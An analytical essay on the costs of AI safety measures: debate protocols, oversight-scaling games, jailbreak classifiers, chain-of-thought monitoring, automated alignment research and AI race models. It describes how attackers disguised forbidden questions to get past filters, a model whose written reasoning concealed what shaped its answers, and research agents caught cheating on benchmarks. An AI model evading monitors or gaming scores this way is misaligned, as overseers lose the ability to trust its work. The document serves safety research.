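If one of an argument's N steps is wrong and nobody knows which, the judge has to check most of the argument to be likely to find the mistake, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Checking m steps at random finds the mistake with probability m/N, so a 95 per cent chance of finding it requires checking 95 per cent of the steps. Long honest arguments are also hard to trust, because a judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only 37 per cent sure that all of them are right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate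 may be able to verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but that these arguments may still have to be short compared with the computing used in training.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. A *prover* breaks its claim into q subclaims, and an *estimator* estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges what remains. The prover gains only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

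Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, so the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error will be about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

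Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that limits what the prover can gain by lying. The estimator may have to consult the prover's model a number of times that grows as

q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²

where n is the length of the question, d is the number of rounds and η is the extra reward that a dishonest prover can still get on average. The length of the question and the number of rounds appear only as modest powers, but the part that depends on q is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and more than ten billion for ten. The two sides' costs are therefore comparable only if the prover uses a few subclaims at a time. η also has to be smaller than the honest prover's reward, and that can shrink with every round.

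How fast the training signal shrinks with each round depends on the argument's *stability*, which is measured by a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For example, when two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do has a ρ of 4. Training needs roughly ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. With ten rounds and five true subclaims in each, a conclusion that needs all five subclaims has a ρ of 5, so training needs about ten million debates. If any three are enough, ρ is 5/3 and training needs about 165. The method is therefore much better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence than to long chains of reasoning. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues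 suggest asking for a Lean proof instead.

An honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover whose argument is unstable, but honest provers with unstable arguments lose too. Developers therefore lose answers that the model knows but can't justify with a stable argument, and this loss of performance is part of the safety tax. The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. The guarantee covers average results over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any one of them.

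It is also unclear whether anyone can obtain the estimator. The proof shows that an efficient one exists, but constructs it with a procedure that requires the true answers, which could take exponential computation to find. Ordinary training would have to find one some other way. The theory is still changing. A July 2026 correction to the paper fixed an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposed another protocol in October.

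### Measuring oversight with games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the reliability of oversight changes with the abilities of both sides. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and gave every model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

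1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, which are based on people's preferences between models' answers. In theory, skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises steadily, and levels off once the model plays perfectly.

| Game | What the overseer does | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success when the opponent is 400 points more able |
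|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one hidden enemy among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. All the success rates fall as the capability gap between supervisor and system widens, with debate levelling off near 50 per cent.

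If the gap stays fixed while both sides improve, the outcome depends on which role benefits more from the improvement. An overseer that is always 400 points behind would do worse and worse at Backdoor Code, as the growth claim predicts, but better and better at Mafia and Wargames. The growth claim may be true of only some kinds of supervision.

The success rates in the table take into account *nesting*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a game gives the overseer an 800-point advantage when both sides are equally able, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and the final system is 1,200 points above the first overseer. Overseeing it directly succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Two steps raise this to 58 per cent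 and four to 80 per cent. Success peaks at 83 per cent with seven steps, after which each extra step adds more risk than it removes.

Nesting doesn't help when the game gives the overseer no such advantage. With a 400-point gap, one step would succeed 9 per cent of the time and two steps 6 per cent. Even the 83 per cent is far from what engineers would normally call a guarantee. If developers had to run the whole sequence four times, the chance of it working every time would be less than half. By comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American standard that a nuclear reactor's core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years.

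These games are probably poor predictors of how often real supervision would succeed. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better, and people could often spot the backdoors easily. In Wargames, another language model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12 per cent of the transcripts, the person the AI was trying to manipulate was an invented scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, so the outcome may depend heavily on the narrator's habits. The researchers also had to instruct the models to be deceptive. A developer could still use the same method on real oversight tasks to test which side gains more from general ability.

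### Tests on newer models

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate on more recent models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers. Compared with hearing only from the proposer, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

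In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the other pairings, a review of correct verdicts found that the judge checked the answer for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

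Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so developers can leave out the later rounds. If writing a criticism takes about as much computing as writing an answer, this roughly doubles the computing needed, not counting the judge. The proportional increase would be about the same for large and small models, provided that one criticism remains enough. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models' answers were harder to criticise but the models were also better critics. The method will stay reliable only if critics improve as fast as answers become harder to criticise.

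In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 507 human participants. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy on questions with two possible answers from 41 to 58 per cent, so they were still wrong about two times in five. Judges who dealt with a single model arguing for one answer did not improve.

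Spending more on human judgement helped somewhat. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65 per cent. Keeping only judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence gave 75 per cent, but required collecting more than three and a half judgements for each one kept.

Replacing people with weaker AI judges would cost much less, but the results were mixed. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though this could be chance, and that of a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

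These experiments tested how well judges evaluate answers, but debate is mainly meant for training models. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on feedback from an AI judge. Reward hacking occurs when a model gets high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure.

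In theory, developers can get very reliable judgments by combining many slightly reliable ones. If judges were each right 58 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of about 230 of them would be right 99 per cent of the time. But if a question misleads most people, asking more of them makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from expanding panels of AI judges from three members to seven.

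## Measured costs of safety training and monitoring in language models

Companies that sell language models mostly rely on training that makes bad behaviour less common and on monitors that catch some of what remains. Neither method guarantees safe behaviour, but researchers have measured how much each reduces performance and how much computing it uses.

Most of these studies report a drop in test scores. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, defines the safety tax on reasoning as the fall in a model's reasoning performance during safety training, or zero if there is no fall. To convert this drop into the extra compute needed for equal capability, a developer would need to know how much more training it takes to recover the lost points. Recovering five points near the top of a test may take far more compute than recovering five in the middle, so equal drops in score can require very different amounts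 of extra compute.

### The first measurements

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic first studied the alignment tax in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). In their work and in a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, alignment training hurt small language models but helped large ones, contrary to the claim that the tax grows with scale.

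Also in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that training InstructGPT on human feedback lowered its scores on some standard tests. They recovered part of the drop by mixing in text from the model's original training. Training a model to give more agreeable answers changes weights that it uses for other tasks. Training on the original text as well penalises changes that damage those tasks.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later, broader study in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The best remedy the study tested, merging models by combining their weights, still left a slight loss.

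All these models were much weaker than today's and did not reason at length before answering. The early trend is still the best evidence of its kind against the claim that safety costs grow with scale, because it compares the same training on models of several sizes. But it doesn't cover tasks that people struggle to judge, since the people giving feedback could tell which answers were better.

### Safety training and reasoning

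Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gave a less encouraging result. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful requests. The examples in one set contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. They measured the model's accuracy on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions, and counted how many of 1,000 harmful requests received a harmful answer.

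| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had raised the model's accuracy by 22.6 points. Training on short refusals then lowered it by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain instead lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, nearly a third of the gain, but left the model giving almost twice as many harmful answers as the original model. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the safety tax was lost performance rather than computing time.

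The results varied a lot between models. SafeChain training lowered accuracy on the science questions by one point for a DeepSeek model and eight points for another model, LIMO. The DeepSeek model's rate of harmful answers fell from 51 to 42 per cent, but LIMO's did not improve, going from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little accuracy because a related model had written the SafeChain examples, which resembled the DeepSeek model's own reasoning.

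How much a model loses from safety training also depends on what counts as harmful. Under the study's criteria, a safe model should refuse a request for a Spanish swear word. Learning to refuse such requests may make a model less useful without making it much safer, and a narrower definition of harm might have led to a smaller loss.

These figures slightly support the growth claim, since the models among the three that gained more accuracy on the science questions from reasoning training also gave more harmful answers afterwards. If that held generally, more capable models would need more repair. But all three models were the same size and came from the same original model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the three that best resisted attacks were all reasoning models. It also found that later training, including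 training on another model's outputs, can weaken safety. The damage in Huang and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from teaching reasoning first and safety second, rather than from a conflict between the two.

Researchers have since tried several ways to avoid the loss. Some build safety examples from a reasoning model's own output, and others freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning while they train the rest. *SAVeR²* first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Even if such methods bring the tax close to zero at 32 billion parameters, researchers may still not know how it changes with model size.

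### Filters on inputs and outputs

Developers can add separate models that block dangerous exchanges without changing the main model's weights. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained two such filters, one for users' requests and one for the model's answers. They listed permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and had a language model generate training examples from the list. The filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

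In the study's best-known result, testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked across most forbidden questions. They were testing an earlier prototype, which refused far more harmless requests than the system with the low refusal figure. In a later public contest, someone found a universal jailbreak.

Attackers had learned to get past the two separate filters, one for requests and one for answers. They scattered a forbidden question through computer code, or told the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with one filter that checks the answer together with the request. This filter used 50 per cent more computation than the pair.

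They then reduced the computation required in two steps. First, a small filter screened everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each leads only to a second look. Second, they added *probes*, which are simple formulas applied to activations the main model has already computed. The final system uses a probe to screen all traffic and combines a probe with a separate filter for the second look.

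The table gives the approximate extra computing for each version. The middle two figures are products of the reported ratios and are rough because the versions guarded different models. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Extra computing | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 24% | 13 | 695,000 |
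| One filter that reads both | 36% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 7% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 1% | 1 | 198,000 |

The fall from 24 to 1 per cent took about a year. It shows that Gooen's proposal to reserve resource-intensive safeguards for risky cases can work, at least for a filter. Better screening was only part of the reason, since a newer and more efficient large filter accounted for a threefold reduction on its own. Refusals also fell. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests in a month of real traffic.

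The evidence that the version with the lowest overhead is also the most robust is much weaker. If testers had found vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the previous version, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with a nearly even chance of finding at most one. Expert testers outside the contest also broke the previous version completely, though this took much effort and automated tools.

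A given filter adds proportionally less computing as the main model grows, because the filter's own computing stays the same. It is less clear whether a small filter can keep protecting larger models. Disguising a conversation currently makes the main model much less capable. In one test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one disguise and to 49 per cent under another. A more capable model might lose less accuracy, and it might understand codes that a small filter can't. Anthropic would then need a larger filter, and the proportion of added computing could stop falling.

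### Reasoning that people can read

A monitor is more effective when it can see how a model reached its decision. Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they act, and a second model can search it for signs of misbehaviour. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers used the term *monitorability tax* for what developers give up to keep this reasoning informative. Longer reasoning usually gives a monitor more information, but it takes more compute to generate.

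Suppose a model can solve a problem in 500 words of reasoning, but must write 2,000 words for a monitor to judge it reliably. If computing is proportional to length, monitoring requires 300 per cent more computing. If the next model needs only 100 words to solve the problem but must still write 2,000 for the monitor, the increase is 1,900 per cent. Progress that shortens reasoning can therefore raise the percentage of extra computing that monitoring requires, even if monitors get no worse.

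OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a change in this direction. The company gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a range of tasks and had a monitor answer questions about what each model had done. In some tasks, the monitor had to tell whether a planted hint had influenced the model's answer. The score rises with both the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent ones it clears.

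Astra scored lower than its predecessor at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because it wrote less and more often wrote almost nothing. In several tasks the gap largely closed when the two models' reasoning was equally long, so a developer could presumably recover some of the lost visibility by making Astra reason longer. But the gap remained in two tasks, where planted information had shifted Astra's answers while its written reasoning gave another justification that appeared independent of that information.

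Astra's actions were easier to interpret than its predecessor's, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully. But a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra than on its predecessor.

This is more direct evidence for the growth claim than most, because it compares two successive models from one company on the same tests. But it covers only one step in capability, and the models differ in other ways. OpenAI does not say how much computing would restore the earlier level of monitorability. The company says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. It also monitors all tool use by Astra's customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this monitoring as having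 a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

Developers can save still more by having models reason without words. In this *latent* reasoning, the intermediate steps are activations that nobody can read directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes probes on the activations and tools that translate them into text as substitutes. It is unclear how much of the lost visibility either recovers. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered a related concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one word and the next. The safety experts it quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

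Other research suggests that models can have readable reasoning without a large loss of performance. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that made models' reasoning more informative on three benchmarks. The training didn't tell the model what any monitor was looking for, which matters because a model trained to please a particular monitor might learn to fool it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between monitorability and ability. The two rose together in some subjects and moved in opposite directions in others. One small model with highly readable reasoning lost a good deal of performance. These studies make the decline in Astra seem less likely to be an inevitable result of scaling, but nobody has published a similar fix for a model as capable as Astra.

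### Safety work that pays for itself

Some writers expect the tax to be negative in many cases. Their main example is training on human feedback, which major developers adopted because it made models more useful as well as better behaved. A volunteer who tested an early version of GPT-4 that was trained only to be helpful called it "totally amoral". The model had proposed targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version, so it had commercial reasons to pay for safety training. They also mention tools that help engineers find faults inside a model, and AI research assistants that split a question into small steps a user can check. Scientists will pay for such assistants because they need accurate answers.

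One objection is that human feedback combines training to answer questions, which makes a model more useful and perhaps more dangerous, with training to refuse some of them, which makes it safer and slightly less useful. A developer who used only the first kind would probably have a more capable product, even though the two together appear to make models both safer and more useful.

A safety technique has a negative tax only if it improves the model more than the best alternative use of the same money. Suppose a technique costs $10 million and raises a model's test score by two points. If spending that $10 million on ordinary training would have raised the score by five points, the developer has given up three points for safety.

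Critics add that the average effect of safety research does not show how much extra a safe system would cost. Most safety projects could improve products, but a developer would also need the last few, which deal with deception or loss of control, and those could remain expensive. Training on human feedback also teaches models to avoid what people recognise as bad, which could make a model look safer than it is.

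Astra may be a recent example of a bonus. OpenAI reports that it handles dangerous requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. In tests of attacks hidden in web pages and documents, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, an eighteenfold cut in failures. But Astra is also more capable generally, and scores on safety tests often improve with general ability, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safety training from the effect of understanding requests better.

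The case for a bonus is convincing for failures that annoy or endanger paying customers, but it gives little reason to expect one for failures that customers would not notice.

### Letting AI do the safety research

Safety methods also take effort to invent, and AI systems may reduce that effort. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces particular safety failures with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

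*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a broader study published by Anthropic, covered ten failures, including deception, flattery, leaks of private information and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each trial had one chip for about half an hour, and the search could continue for 48 hours. The copies shared their results and built on each other's methods.

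Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.85 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not score well by exploiting a single test. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This last result is mildly encouraging about scaling, though the larger models were still small by commercial standards.

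For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 per cent, but the second figure is an average over six human proposals. Claude's lead over the best of the six was only 20 per cent. The people also could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts.

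An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. A full run of five copies working for up to 48 hours could cost $960, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The automated team passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, at a cost of about $130. The human effort cost up to $4,800 per failure. Neither sum includes the chips used for training or the work of choosing and checking the benchmarks, which people would have to repeat for each new failure.

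The study found an alignment tax, but its pass mark was too lenient to catch it. Anthropic's summary says the methods worked without degrading capabilities, because the study rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But with only a few hundred questions per test, the check could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If the methods had no effect on this skill and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The results aren't fully independent, however, since every method faced the same questions.

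In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. Anthropic calls the new recipe roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its usual one. That figure overstates the saving, because Sonnet optimised its examples for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Anthropic's usual training also has to cover much more than these ten failures.

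These experiments are evidence against the discovery claim for failures that a program can score. An agent can try hundreds of fixes when each takes half an hour, and here the agents needed no ideas from experts. Runs that started from a human idea did no better than the others.

Researchers would get far fewer attempts at fixing failures that appear only after a model has worked independently for days. Chen and colleagues worry that progress on these failures will be slower than progress in capability, where feedback is easier to get. Cotton-Barratt expected the safety tax to rise for the same reason. Some failures have no benchmark, perhaps because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

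A developer also has to decide whether to trust the agents doing the research. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Can we safely automate alignment research* considers the case where the research is hard to evaluate and the AI may be scheming against its supervisors. A developer would then have to pay for checking the work, and the $4 an hour would be a poor guide to the total cost.

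### The cost of certification is missing

Even a perfect score on one of the study's benchmarks would have been weak evidence. The benchmarks contain about 200 examples on average, and by the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1.5 per cent, and only for similar questions. OpenAI added a similar warning to Astra's system card six days after its release, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

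A persistent attacker can also get past a model that rarely fails. Astra fails against 0.21 per cent of the hidden attacks in OpenAI's test. If an attacker could make 1,000 independent attempts at those odds, the chance of at least one success would be 88 per cent.

The 1 per cent overhead of Anthropic's newest filter likewise covers only running it, not the testing needed to put a bound on how often it fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attempt in ten million gets through, testers would need 30 million attempts without a success, about 150 times as many as they made. At the pace of the original testing, that would take more than 250,000 hours, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack the testers had thought of.

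## What the extra cost does under competition

A company that spent 250,000 hours testing a filter would probably launch well after a rival that skipped the tests. Extra spending can hurt a company as much as delay. Suppose two companies sell similar AI services for $100, and an unsafe service costs $80 to provide. A safety tax of 20 per cent raises the cost to $96 and cuts the profit on each sale from $20 to $4. If the unsafe company then lowers its price to $95, it still makes $15 on each sale, while the safe company must either match that price and lose $1 on each sale or lose customers.

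Delay matters most if the first developer to reach some level of capability gets a lasting advantage. If a careful project takes as much extra time as Yudkowsky estimates, it needs a long head start to win. Developers who expect to lose may cut back on safety even if they would all prefer that nobody did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as a collective-action problem, in which each developer responds reasonably to its own situation but the result is less safe.

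### A race to be first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much safety competitors in such a race would give up. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

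The teams end up at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and suppose neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, and winning instead of losing is worth s, so it gains 0.01s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it 0.005. Cutting safety therefore pays until s falls to one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. In general, the teams choose

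s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if this is more than 1.

Knowing more makes the teams less safe. If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of x/2. The more capable team wins, and the higher of two random capabilities averages two-thirds, so average safety is one-third and the risk is 67 per cent. Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to set its own safety below s − Δ. It gains by doing so only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can choose Δ/e without being overtaken. The average lead is one-third, which again makes the risk 67 per cent.

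The table gives the risk of disaster for this case and some variations. Doubling the capability lost to safety has the same effect as halving µ.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Safety costs half as much | 0% | 33% | 42% |
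| Safety costs twice as much | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, with e at 0.5 and µ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

In the model, the danger depends on how long safety takes relative to the differences between teams. If complete safety takes four months, a leader that is six months ahead has time for all of it. If its lead shrinks to two months and enmity is 1, it has time for only half. A rising safety tax would therefore make the race more dangerous, but so would a constant tax if competitors caught up.

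The finding about information is less secure. *Information in risky technology races* describes a later model in which public knowledge of capabilities seems to help, at least in the early, uncertain stages of development. It also warns against relying heavily on any one model, including its own.

People may not weigh risks as carefully as these teams do, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between safe development and faster but riskier development. The researchers varied the maximum risk. Participants' unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk or their own attitude to it. If developers behave the same way, evidence that AI is more dangerous than they thought may do little to slow the ones that are behind. But developers may behave differently,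 because a company has much more to lose than players in a short game do.

### When safety becomes cheaper

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing what teams must give up for safety always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero. A team gets the same reward for any AI that wins and works, so it has no reason to make the AI more capable than it needs to be to win. In Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues' *safety-performance model*, better systems earn more, and developers can use part of the gain from a safety breakthrough to improve performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains how this could leave AI just as risky as before.

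For example, suppose each unit of performance adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, and competition has led companies to build systems with a performance of 10. A breakthrough then halves the risk at every level of performance. If the companies stay at 10, the risk falls from 10 to 5 per cent. If they move up to 20 to beat their rivals, the risk returns to 10 per cent. If nobody can yet build anything above 15 and they move up to that limit, the risk falls to 7.5 per cent. Seat belts and bicycle helmets also encourage people to take more risk, but this usually cancels only some of the benefit, whereas competition can cancel all of it.

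Oddly, this means a breakthrough may help most when companies care little about safety. Such companies already build the most capable systems they can, so they cannot trade the extra safety for more performance. Companies that had been holding back can, and a small improvement may only lead them to take more risks. In rare cases the total risk could even rise, though Modeling Cooperation considers the necessary assumptions quite restrictive. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety breakthrough enables more capable systems.

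*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar effect. In its model, each of three companies decides how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Faster research improves a company's chance of leading the market, but leaves less time for safety research before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, but each considers only its own loss. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when the companies race, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive and the companies keep the same pace, the chance falls to 63 per cent. But the companies speed up, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent.

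A lower safety tax therefore does not by itself show that the world is safer. Researchers would also have to check whether developers kept the same standard of safety or used the saving to build more dangerous systems sooner.

### Why developers might pay anyway

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that competition does not always reduce safety, because customers may value reliable systems and courts may hold developers liable for harm. In the two-service example, the safe company could recover its extra $16 if customers would pay that much more for its service. The unsafe company would also lose its cost advantage if it expected to pay $16 in damages per sale.

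Liability becomes a weaker incentive for caution as the possible harm grows. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it would ignore at least nine-tenths of the loss when deciding how careful to be. Insurance or fines imposed before any harm occurs could make up some of the difference. Customers are also unlikely to pay for protection against failures that mostly hurt other people. Liability and customer demand should work best for frequent, visible failures, which are also the ones that ordinary testing can find.

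A leader could also use its head start for safety work. Under the formula Δ/e, halving the enmity doubles the safety that a given lead allows. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states rather than companies and is fairly encouraging about moderate rivalries. In its model, a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. However, *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* argues that a careful group would need more than a year's lead. The lead would also have to last through the period when the safety tax is highest, which Cotton-Barratt expects to come after AI has surpassed people at research.

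If nobody has such a lead, a rule could make every developer accept the extra burden. In Gan's model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The rule that would be best for the three companies together stretches this period to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. Under that rule, companies use only 0.06 per cent of their computing for capability research. If one company follows it alone, its rivals cut their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 per cent. With a milder rule that delays the end of the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent.

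Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose to spend half their computing on research, so the model can't show whether real companies would race this hard. It also leaves out income from customers, which is one of the main reasons a company might choose to be careful. The estimated benefit of a rule depends heavily on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the best rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Any such rule would need enforcement, because a company could improve its chance of winning by secretly speeding up.

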